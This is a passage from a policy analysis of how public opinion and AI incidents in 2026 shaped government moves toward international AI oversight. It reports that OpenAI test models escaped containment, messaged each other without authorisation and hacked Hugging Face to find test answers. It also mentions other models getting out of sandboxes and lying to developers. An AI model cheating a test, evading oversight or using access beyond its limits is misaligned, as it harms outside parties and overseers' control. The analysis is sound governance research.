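Most of these questions are about domestic rules. The survey question closest to intrusive oversight concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, found that 74 per cent wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning such weapons, with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81 per cent in 2024. Respondents first read a briefing and the best arguments on both sides, which makes the result more reliable than an answer given without thought. More than 60 per cent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the warning that enemies might use such weapons anyway.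 But respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, and those who join may differ from the general public.

Americans also seem open to international bodies for AI in general. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey for the research organisation RAND that asked a representative sample of 2,000 adults whom they would trust to manage the most powerful AI systems. The choices were the American government, another country's government, a company, a public-private partnership, a partnership of several countries, and no oversight. Respondents preferred the multinational and public-private partnerships, even though they had earlier rated American dominance in AI as very important. But a partnership could mean anything from a shared research centre to a team of inspectors, so this result doesn't show support for rung 4 or 5.

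Support for international cooperation is lower when people consider it on its own. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that in June 2026, before the incident, 55 per cent of likely voters supported international coordination on AI standards and 26 per cent opposed it. In the same survey, 78 per cent preferred mandatory domestic safety standards to no regulation.

Support for oversight depends heavily on how a poll words the question and what alternatives it offers. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent, a spread three times as large as the change Navigator measured between December and October. When the institute asked about a ban on local data centres, 57 per cent chose the ban over data centres with no AI rules, but only 38 per cent chose it over an alternative that included safeguards.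 After a disaster, a government would probably offer strict national regulation as an alternative to foreign inspectors, who might lose support in the same way.

A survey experiment could separate the effect of a disaster from background trends. Researchers would show a random half of respondents a realistic news report of an AI disaster and the other half a neutral story, then ask everyone whether foreign inspectors should be allowed into American laboratories. Because the groups are random, a clear difference between them would have to come from the report. But the experiment would measure only people's reactions a few minutes after reading. After a real disaster, companies and governments would spend months arguing about the cause, and many people would hear their own party's version.

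### Why public support rarely decides the matter

Public opinion and American policy on AI were already far apart in the autumn of 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on a poll in which 64 per cent of adults held that view and about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. President Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Just under half of the respondents rated competition with China as highly important, and 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

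He could ignore them with little political risk partly because few Americans thought either main party was better at dealing with AI. Voters who see no difference between the parties on an issue can't punish one of them for it. AI also ranks below inflation and the economy among people's priorities, according to Navigator Research. A disaster could change both attitudes, especially if one party made AI safety its cause.

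Even if a crisis frightened voters, a government could respond with stricter rules at home, as Sweden and Germany did when they turned away from nuclear power. Few people would notice whether the officials who tested the models were American or foreign, but the AI companies and the defence and intelligence agencies would.

The US government, for example, opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons even though three quarters of the public supported a ban. Public backing would matter more if a president already wanted a treaty and needed votes in the Senate. Inspecting frontier AI would also require China's consent, and public backing would not help secure it because China's leaders face no competitive elections.

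## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. It was the most serious of several such incidents that year. Nobody died and the damage was slight, so the government responses are early evidence of how states react to minor incidents, but only weak evidence of how they would react to a disaster.

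### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well models could attack flawed software. It had loosened the safeguards that normally stop models from doing such work, to find the limits of their ability, and had put them in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet connection. The models got online anyway. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that they were looking for the test's solutions and broke into Hugging Face because it seemed likely to have them. They were trying to cheat, and nobody had told them to attack a real company.

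The first signs were more than two months old by then. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's fuller account of 26 August, dates the first unauthorised message between the models to 12 May. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access. But when the models' activity caused a server failure in early July, the managers handling it did not know how far the problem had gone. They repaired the server and resumed the tests.

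That same week, governments met in Geneva for the UN's Global Dialogue. The central question was whether AI could benefit everyone safely and fairly, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Delegates could not have discussed the case, because OpenAI's own managers did not yet understand it, and the models did not enter Hugging Face's systems until 11 July, four days after the meeting closed.

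Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was, and reported it to the local police. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on their own network on 19 July, linked it to the Hugging Face attack the next day, and told the public on 21 July. The attack went unattributed for nine days, and the public learned who was responsible on the tenth.

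The harm was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and had apparently not altered the public models that other developers download. In OpenAI's later and somewhat worse account, models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one, used four accounts belonging to other people on other online services, and gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

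Whether this was loss of control depends on the meaning of "promptly". The models clearly acted outside the limits that OpenAI had set. Staff took eight days to notice, then began shutting down the tests the same day. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers regard the incident as the first real case of loss of control. There seems to be little reason to treat it as less serious than if staff had spent those eight days trying and failing to stop the models.

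### Who had to tell whom

No law obliged OpenAI to disclose any of this. California and New York have recently passed laws that require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Booth quotes Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an AI law think tank, who expects that with the bar so high "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's law, said that the version the legislature passed would have covered the July incident, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it before the governor signed.

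The 1986 nuclear notification convention has the same kind of gap, and would probably not have covered the Three Mile Island accident. A reporting threshold set for disasters will exclude most warning shots, which are by definition less severe.

An international duty to notify like the one on rung 2 of the ladder would have made little difference in July either. A government can't report what a company has not told it, and the company did not know until 20 July, then published within a day. A duty would have given governments earlier warning only if it also covered early signs, such as a model under test reaching the internet without permission. On OpenAI's dates, it would then have applied from late May, about eight weeks earlier. Companies would resist such a rule because they would have to report every leak in a test environment, and one OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken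 out of such environments before.

The public record comes almost entirely from the two companies and from outsiders whom OpenAI chose to let in. Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July. Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure on OpenAI to publish its own, which it did a month later. Two research groups that evaluate AI systems, METR and Redwood Research, studied the models' behaviour and published their findings separately, and the security firm CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's account of what the models had done. This outside scrutiny was better than the Chinese government allowed in Wuhan, but it still depended on the consent of the company under investigation.

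### A shared danger or a careless test

In this case the responsible company confessed, and people argued over what the incident meant, whereas governments had argued over who was responsible for COVID-19. Chatham House thought that how people interpret a crisis largely decides whether it leads to a repair or to negotiation.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the system had cheated at its task rather than run amok. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, replied that "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, even if the models had no malicious goals. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought that OpenAI had neither isolated nor monitored the models particularly well during the test, and Joshua Saxe,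 a security specialist, said the company should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world entirely.

OpenAI's findings support both readings. It had monitoring software that would have alerted its staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but had not switched it on for these tests. That sounds like a lapse one company can fix by itself. But OpenAI called the incident "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world", and expected many other models, including some that anyone can download, to soon have similar abilities. If that is right, better safeguards at OpenAI would solve only a small part of the problem.

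The remedies that followed mostly match the first reading. This may be because that reading is more accurate, but it is also much less demanding for everyone who would have to act.

### What Washington was already doing

American policy began to change before the July incident. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. It attributed the change to models that find software flaws unusually quickly, beginning with Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public. The same day, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) covered new agreements that let the Commerce Department test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The executive order on voluntary access before release followed in June.

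The year's most forceful action also came before the incident. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may go to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The government seems to have feared that foreigners could get round the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic was able to restore the models on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis on the legal website Lawfare, concluded that the voluntary scheme had become a licensing system in practice.

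At home, then, the US government already had a power very close to rung 6. It could order a company to stop offering a model, and it did so without a disaster to prompt it and without a treaty, new law or inspector. The purpose was to keep a dangerous capability away from other countries, whereas international oversight would show foreigners more of what American companies have. The fear of AI-run hacking that led Washington to act quickly in June also gives it a reason to refuse foreign inspectors.

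### The responses in order

The table lists the main official responses after 21 July, with OpenAI's own pauses for comparison. "None" in the last column means the step created no oversight between states, though it may have been useful domestically.

| Date in 2026 | Response | International rung |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | The White House is monitoring the incident | None |
| Late July | Members of Congress call for new measures | None |
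| 4 August | The White House meets AI companies about reviewing models before release | None |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training | None |
| 2 September | All G20 members endorse non-binding principles for light regulation of AI | 1 |
| 7 and 14 September | The UN's human rights chief calls for international red lines and criticises self-regulation | None agreed |
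| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | None |
| By 24 September | World leaders at the UN call for a slower and better coordinated race | None agreed |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | None |
| 30 November | The British prime minister proposes a "Manchester Compact" | 2 proposed, perhaps higher |
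| 3 December | The White House announces a deadline for hiring outside auditors | None |

The US government first responded by monitoring the situation, as Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* two days after OpenAI's admission. On 4 August officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss how the government would review frontier models before launch. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) connected the meeting to the recent incidents, although the review dates back to the June order.

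The White House then decided to keep the review framework secret. Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. There are respectable reasons for secrecy, since publishing a test of hacking ability could help people build hacking tools. But a government that won't tell its own citizens how it reviews AI models is far from letting another government check those reviews.

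### The pauses

OpenAI went further than any government asked it to. In August it stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and safety work and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The company reported significant costs and delays. In September, another research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and then ran its frontier training without a live internet connection.

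These pauses matter for the argument about oversight because they weaken the common excuse that a company that stops will lose its place. Stuart Russell's account of company heads who would like to "disarm" but can't do it alone implies the same thing. OpenAI stopped part of its work twice in two months and remained among the leaders. But the pauses lasted only about two weeks and eleven days, and OpenAI chose when each one ended, so they don't show whether a company could keep its place after a six-month pause.

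Nobody outside could order the pauses or check them. As a model for states they are on no rung at all.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, and an order of the same day told federal agencies to use it. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

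- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the faults it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors who receive reports from all of the others

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties but leaves open the possibility of laws later. Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it only "a start". The president's AI adviser, David Sacks, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

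The document's content, as well as its date, suggests that the incidents shaped it. Companies are to make sure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways, a clause that would probably not have been written in 2025. Mascellino traces the clause to disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from test environments into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had reported an incident of its own.

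On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies would form their internal safety teams and hire their outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies are to choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards the auditors will apply. The deadlines are still an improvement on September, when the accord had none.

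The American nuclear industry made a similar choice after Three Mile Island, when it set up its own inspectors. Its system was arguably stricter, because plant managers answered to their peers, whereas an AI company will pick and pay its own auditor. Few people in any country know how to audit a frontier laboratory. If AI follows the same course, the accord could produce more of them, but it would give the United States no reason to share them.

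### The G20, China and the UN

One international text from these months has both American and Chinese support. G20 ministers and officials met in North Carolina in early September, six weeks after OpenAI's admission, and all members, including China and Russia, endorsed the American-backed Carolina Principles. These non-binding principles encourage governments to regulate AI sector by sector, work closely with companies in evaluating new technology, and avoid creating new regulatory agencies. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), adopted at the same meeting, opens with productivity, growth and the revival of factories.

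This counts as rung 1 at best. It is also a step away from oversight, since the principles discourage new agencies and an international inspectorate would be one. The United States had begun the year with a policy that the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) called "the rejection of global governance", and that policy did not change in July.

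China had little reason to press for more. Chatham House argued that shared harm helped governments agree after the 2008 financial crisis, but the July incident came from an American laboratory and harmed American companies. A Chinese official reading OpenAI's reports would learn that advanced models can be hard to contain, but also that an American company had a model that could find unknown flaws in other companies' systems with nobody directing it. That official would probably not conclude that China should slow down.

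Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made the strongest statements at the UN. On 7 September he told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI, and he called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). A week later he wrote in an open letter that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient". Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) links the wider debate to the July incident, Anthropic's disclosures, and the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

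Türk's office can persuade but cannot bind anyone. Red lines would also leave open the question of inspection, as the Geneva Protocol's ban on using chemical weapons did.

World leaders took up the theme at the UN later that month. In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and strongly wants an agreement, so its request for practical solutions is some evidence that the speeches contained few concrete commitments.

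### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made the most specific proposal by a major government. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by his office, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. Britain intends to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

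Disclosure of incidents would put the compact on rung 2, if governments accept it as a duty. The term "independent checks" is vague, and their rung depends on how they would work. If each country's own auditors checked its own companies, as under the White House Accord, the compact would stay on rung 2. It would reach rung 3 if governments questioned one another's results, and rung 4 if a body could send assessors without a government's invitation. Diplomats tend to use the word "compact" for texts without legal force, so it is safer to assume a lower rung.

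The G20 is a better place to negotiate AI oversight than it may seem, because its leaders created the Financial Stability Board, with its peer reviews, soon after the 2008 crash. But in 2009 the United States was among the countries asking for common checks. In 2027 Britain will need the United States and China to agree to a text that goes beyond the principles both countries endorsed in September.

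Burnham has also put international principles ahead of the British AI law that a parliamentary committee called for in September. A country that requires no incident reports from its own laboratories will find it harder to ask for them from others. The states that pushed hardest for nuclear inspections in the 1990s could point to what they already did at home.

The highest rung that any government clearly proposed was rung 2, with a hint of something higher. States agreed only on rung 1, where they had already been before July.

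### Proposals from outside government

Basu describes Amodei, who set out his position in an essay called *We must pace the frontier*, as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. Pacing between rivals would require inspection. An American company that slowed down would want to know that its Chinese competitors were doing so too, and a promise would not be enough when a secret training run could win the race. Somebody would have to count chips or visit data centres, which means rung 4 at least, and rung 5 if anyone suspected an undeclared site. Amodei's own position shows the difficulty, since Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors included both a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

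Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton, also an international lawyer, argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026) that warnings from the leaders of AI companies make urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI necessary. Such warnings are a different kind of evidence from an accident. People rarely warn about a technology they profit from, so the warnings deserve attention, but governments can dismiss them as marketing or self-interest more easily than they could dismiss radioactive fallout.

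Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW when its inspectors went into Syria, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments must manage AI as they have managed other global dangers, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. They are right that governments have done this before, but the two precedents reached very different levels of oversight. The rules on disease stop well short of the nuclear inspections on rung 5, and those inspections fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons. Similar oversight of AI would require the United States and China to accept inspections that the nuclear powers have mostly asked of other countries.

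### How much one mild year can tell

The first of the two questions is whether a crisis produces an international agreement. By early December, the incidents of 2026 had produced none that states would not have signed anyway, but this is limited evidence.

One reason is the size of the harm. In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, a government starts with a 1 per cent estimate of the chance of catastrophe and accepts a notification duty at 2 per cent. If the events of July had raised its estimate by half, to 1.5 per cent, it would still have refused, just as a government that had learned nothing would. We therefore can't infer much from inaction after a mild warning shot about what the same government would do after a severe one. Polls, which moved only a little over these months, don't settle the matter either.

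Small incidents might even make governments harder to alarm, because each one that ends without casualties makes the next look more ordinary. In April, before OpenAI announced its breach, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had gained unauthorised access during internal use, which a researcher discovered when the model emailed him.

It is also hard to tell which measures the incidents caused. Some American measures that came after July were under way before then, and Burnham's stated worry was AI that improves itself, a broader subject than one break-in. The White House Accord's clause on hacking is the best evidence of a direct effect, since both its content and its date match the incidents, but that effect was national and voluntary. People who expect more of warning shots could fairly answer that, ten weeks after OpenAI's admission, an administration that took office promising to free AI from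 constraints had persuaded six rival companies to accept outside auditors. This is a real change, and it follows the same pattern as the response to Three Mile Island.

The period is also short, though less so than it seems. By 5 December, 137 days had passed since OpenAI's admission. At the same point after Chernobyl, government experts had finished drafting both conventions almost four weeks earlier, and the session that adopted them was about two weeks away. The Manchester Compact is still a plan for 2027. Agreement took longer after other shocks, with six years between the discovery of Iraq's secret programme and the Additional Protocol, so a late agreement remains possible. But governments would still need to have July's events in mind after several more generations of models.

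## Which kinds of AI disaster could move states up the ladder

No AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl has happened yet, and the incidents of 2026 were too mild to show what governments would do after one. Negotiators would also face different problems after a blackout, a pandemic or a secret training run, because each would hurt different people, leave different evidence and put different secrets at stake. The earlier crises allow rough judgements about which kinds of disaster would bring outside oversight of AI.

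### Two checklists

Based on a comparison of Chernobyl, COVID-19 and several other cases, a shock tends to produce an international agreement when five conditions hold: an existing institution can bring states together and draft a text, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests don't conflict with cooperation, and a workable remedy is ready. All five held after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The UN Environment Programme had a framework for negotiation, and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes for the gases responsible. States adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later.

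This checklist helps predict whether states will agree on something, but it is little help in predicting how far they will go. Most of the five conditions also held after Chernobyl, but governments refused regular inspections.

Researchers who want governments to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking, have drawn up a stricter test. They ask eight things about a possible warning shot:

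- Is it likely to happen at all?
- Will it come while governments can still act?
- Will people feel it viscerally, as they would a power cut or a death?
- Will it happen suddenly enough that nobody has time to get used to it?
- Will it surprise people who were not already worried?
- Will people attribute it to AI, whether or not they are right?
- Will it turn them against AI development?
- Does a well-formed policy response exist, with people in a position to push it, and have easier policies already failed?

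Whether a disaster turns people against the technology matters more for AI than it did for nuclear power, because many people would respond to an AI-run cyberattack by calling for better AI to stop the next one. Hardly anybody responded to Chernobyl by calling for more powerful reactors.

Only the second checklist covers whether weaker measures have already failed, and neither covers who would bear the burden of inspection. Both points seemed to matter a great deal in the weapons cases, so the judgements in the table take them into account. These judgements are inferences from a few past crises, and someone who weighed those crises differently could reasonably move several results by a rung.

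| Disaster | Who suffers | Who gets the blame | Does a weaker rule visibly fail? | Likeliest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system that nobody controls blacks out several countries | Millions of people in those countries | The developer, if investigators can trace the system | Barely; there is only a voluntary norm on attacks by states | Rung 2: a duty to report loss of control |
| Somebody makes a pandemic virus with AI help | People everywhere | Perhaps nobody for years | Only if a state broke the ban on biological weapons | Rung 2, in health and laboratory safety |
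| AI-driven trading causes a financial crash | All the major economies | Banks, funds and their AI suppliers | Yes, bank supervision | Rung 4, for the financial sector's use of AI |
| Autonomous weapons set off a clash between two states | Two armed forces and people nearby | Each side blames the other | No, because no treaty deals specifically with these weapons | Rung 2, between the two states |
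| A laboratory loses control of a system and contains it | Nobody outside the company | The company | Only the company's own safety promises | Rung 1 |
| A state or company turns out to have hidden a dangerous system | Nobody yet | Whoever hid it | Yes, if a duty to report already existed | Rung 5 for most states if the duty existed, otherwise nothing new |

### A blackout, a pandemic and a crash

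Suppose an AI system escapes its operators and shuts down power grids in several countries for a week. Of the six disasters, this one most resembles Chernobyl. Every affected government would urgently want to know what the system was, where it was running and whether it might cause more outages, and a notification duty would meet that need.

The public would certainly notice an AI-enabled attack on infrastructure, but disruption to daily life seems to alarm people more than technical sophistication does. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States, never reached the pipeline's controls, but it caused queues and panic buying and drew in the White House.

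It would be harder to establish who was responsible than it was in 1986. The developer might blame the company that deployed the system, which might blame a hacker or the grid operator's settings. If the system was built on a model that anyone can download, no company would have a record of its use. A government could also respond to the blackout by protecting its own grid. And since any system that can switch off a country's electricity is a weapon, defence ministries would want to keep foreign inspectors away from similar systems. Rung 2 therefore seems the most likely result, and reaching it would probably take longer than five months. The IAEA already included both Cold War blocs, while the network of AI testing institutes doesn't include China.

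An AI-assisted pandemic could do far more harm than a disaster that is easier to trace to AI, and still have less effect on AI oversight. Investigators would have to prove that somebody made the virus, and then that AI gave important help. The origin of a pandemic can be hard to establish, and scientists still dispute where the 1918 influenza began. Even a virus known to be man-made might carry no sign that its maker had consulted a chatbot. An AI company could search its records for relevant conversations, but it may have deleted them, and it would have a reason to hide what it found. A careful criminal would split the work among several accounts and models, or download a model and leave no record with any company.

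Even if AI's role were clearly proven, most of the anger would be directed at the people who released the virus. The natural remedies would be stricter controls on biology laboratories and on companies that make DNA to order, and faster vaccines. AI companies would offer to help with all three. States might tighten their duties to report outbreaks, but they are unlikely to give inspectors access to AI laboratories, since COVID-19 did not persuade them to give WHO access to outbreak sites.

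A financial crash is the only one of the six that could plausibly take all the major economies to rung 4. Suppose banks and funds around the world rely on the same few AI models, and in a bad week the models all sell the same assets. The losses would be widely shared, and no government would have to defend itself against the others. The crash would also expose a gap in the financial supervision that states already accept. IMF assessors could start asking regulators which models their banks depend on and how trading would continue if a supplier failed. Chatham House notes that the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis coordination arrangements to shocks involving AI.

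But these assessors would check how banks use AI, and would have no reason to visit the laboratories that train the models. People might not even see the crash as an AI disaster. If investigators decided that excessive borrowing was the main cause, governments would reform borrowing rules, as they did after 2008.

### A clash, a contained escape and a hidden system

Autonomous weapons could start a clash that neither government wanted, for example if two navies' patrol drones misread each other's movements and opened fire. Each side would blame the other and keep its own data secret. But the frightened governments would share a strong interest in being able to talk quickly. Washington and Moscow had the same interest after the Cuban missile crisis and set up a hotline. An agreement to warn each other about drone patrols would be a similar step. The two governments might also ban certain uses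 of autonomous weapons, with each using its own intelligence services to check that the other complied.

Inspection would expose the armed forces' most closely guarded systems and prove little, because a software update could change a drone's autonomy an hour after the inspectors left. The public might not turn against these weapons either. Ukraine presents its ground robots as machines that are destroyed in place of soldiers, an argument that could appeal to voters anywhere. People have also had years to get used to armed drones.

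AI researchers may find it more alarming for a laboratory to lose control of a system and then contain it than for a blackout to occur. A model that copied itself somewhere it could run without permission would be direct evidence that people may be unable to stop such systems. National security officials might see only a fault that a company had repaired, and would probably react more strongly to an AI that could design a new weapon or break into a power station. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 went further than a contained escape, but it produced no new international agreement.

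Forecasting research suggests that such evidence does little to persuade people who start out unconvinced. In a study involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 0.1 per cent. They expected to raise their estimate to 1 per cent if evaluators found a model that could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. That is a tenfold increase, but in the worked example, which uses invented numbers, a government at 1 per cent still refuses even a notification duty. The sceptics expected to raise their estimate only to 0.25 per cent after a series of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They may have assumed that the world would react strongly to such disasters and so reduce the danger, in which case their small adjustment is weaker evidence of how alarmed they would be.

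Some researchers have suggested making a contained escape more persuasive by letting the model believe it had got out, feeding it simulated responses from the outside world, and recording what it did next. A recording of a model trying to build a weapon would be much harder to dismiss than a log of copied files, though critics could still say the laboratory had staged it.

The discovery of a hidden AI system might move states furthest up the ladder, even if nobody were hurt, because it is the closest parallel to the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. A whistleblower might reveal that a government had trained a dangerous model and denied it, or satellite pictures might show an undeclared data centre. The outcome would depend heavily on whether the government had broken a rule. If it had no duty to report, its rivals would learn only that they were behind, and would probably speed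 up their own work.

If such a duty existed, as it might under the Manchester Compact, governments could see where it had failed and ask for access to sites like the one that had been missed. If a third country had hidden the system, the United States and China could both support inspections aimed at such countries, much as the nuclear powers supported the Additional Protocol. But if the United States or China had hidden it, the other would be more likely to treat the discovery as proof that no agreement could be trusted. Even rung 5 could therefore leave the two leading AI powers uninspected.

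### How a disaster could make states less willing

A government frightened by AI might take control of the companies that build it. Once a laboratory belonged to a defence programme, its model weights would be state secrets, and inspectors would be asking to enter a military site. This might satisfy the public, since somebody would finally be in charge, while making international oversight harder to negotiate.

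Governments might also respond to a disaster by developing AI faster. In 2025, hackers used Anthropic's Claude to carry out most of the steps in an espionage campaign, and the company answered calls to stop developing such models by saying that defenders needed the same abilities. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect similar arguments after worse events. If a terrorist made a bioweapon with AI, companies could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, companies could say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

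Anger at a rival could also draw attention away from AI. An enemy state would be most likely to attack a power grid during a wider confrontation, when few people would be thinking about how AI companies train their models. People would blame the attacker, and its victims would want more powerful weapons of the same kind.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to build artificial general intelligence, gives a reason to expect that a warning shot would change little, even among rational competitors. Each developer compares its payoff from deploying a system first with its payoff from coming second. A catastrophe would lower both payoffs by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

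Suppose, for illustration, that winning the race is worth 100, coming second is worth nothing, and whoever deploys first has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that does 200 units of harm to each side. The leader can expect 100 − 20 = 80 and the follower −20, so going first is worth 100 more than going second. If a warning shot leads both sides to raise their estimate of the harm to 600, the leader expects 40 and the follower −60, so going first is still worth 100 more.

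The effect of a warning shot is worse if each side trusts itself more than its rival. If each thinks its own risk is 10 per cent and its rival's is 20 per cent, the warning shot increases the advantage of going first from 120 to 160. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that a warning shot would help only if it was severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause.

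The comparison leaves out the possibility that both sides stop, which would give each of them 0. With equal risks and an even chance of winning, each side expects 50 − 20 = 30 from the race before the warning shot and 50 − 60 = −10 after it, so both would then prefer a joint halt. But a side that secretly kept going while its rival stopped could still expect 40. The shock therefore creates a reason to negotiate, but neither side could safely agree to a halt without inspection, which is the part states have found hardest to accept.

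Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that governments learn the right lesson from a shock. Many scientists thought it possible that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory accident, and If Anyone Builds It notes that the world still did not ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although few researchers do this work and a ban would have cost little. The September 11 attacks, by contrast, led the United States to overthrow the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares see some hope in that precedent, because politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster to do it. But officials who already wanted a faster national AI programme could use the same disaster just as easily.

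### Whether the warning would come in time

A disaster that convinced governments to accept intrusive oversight might happen only after they had lost the ability to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to overpower humanity would not reveal itself through a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so the disasters people survive will come from much weaker systems. Those disasters will tend to draw attention to the dangers of weak systems, such as misuse by criminals.

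They also think that people will get used to the milder warning signs. When AI models first lied to their developers or tried to escape, they did so in contrived laboratory tests and only some of the time. Each later attempt will seem familiar. Developers have a reason to play down each one, so experts may never agree on what any single event means.

The argument assumes that AI systems will jump sharply from too weak to be very dangerous to too strong to stop. If their abilities grow more gradually, some failures could be both serious and survivable, and governments would have time to learn from them. Nobody knows which will happen. A government that waits for clear evidence is betting on gradual growth, and if the jump is sharp, it won't get another chance to act.

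Surviving a disaster also helps only if people can find out what went wrong. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to wiring near a leaking coolant line, and later flights reached the moon. AI developers can't yet trace a model's behaviour to its causes, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. Some failures are still easy to find and fix. Part of what went wrong at OpenAI in July, for example, was that nobody had switched on the monitoring software. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore go too far when they take the difficulty of tracing a model's behaviour as a sign that AI companies are not close enough to success to learn from their accidents. But inspectors sent in after a disaster would also struggle to find out why the model itself behaved as it did.

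Slow diplomacy makes the problem worse, because if an AI treaty took as long as the Additional Protocol, developers could build the systems it was meant to prevent before it took effect.

### The case that a crisis could still work

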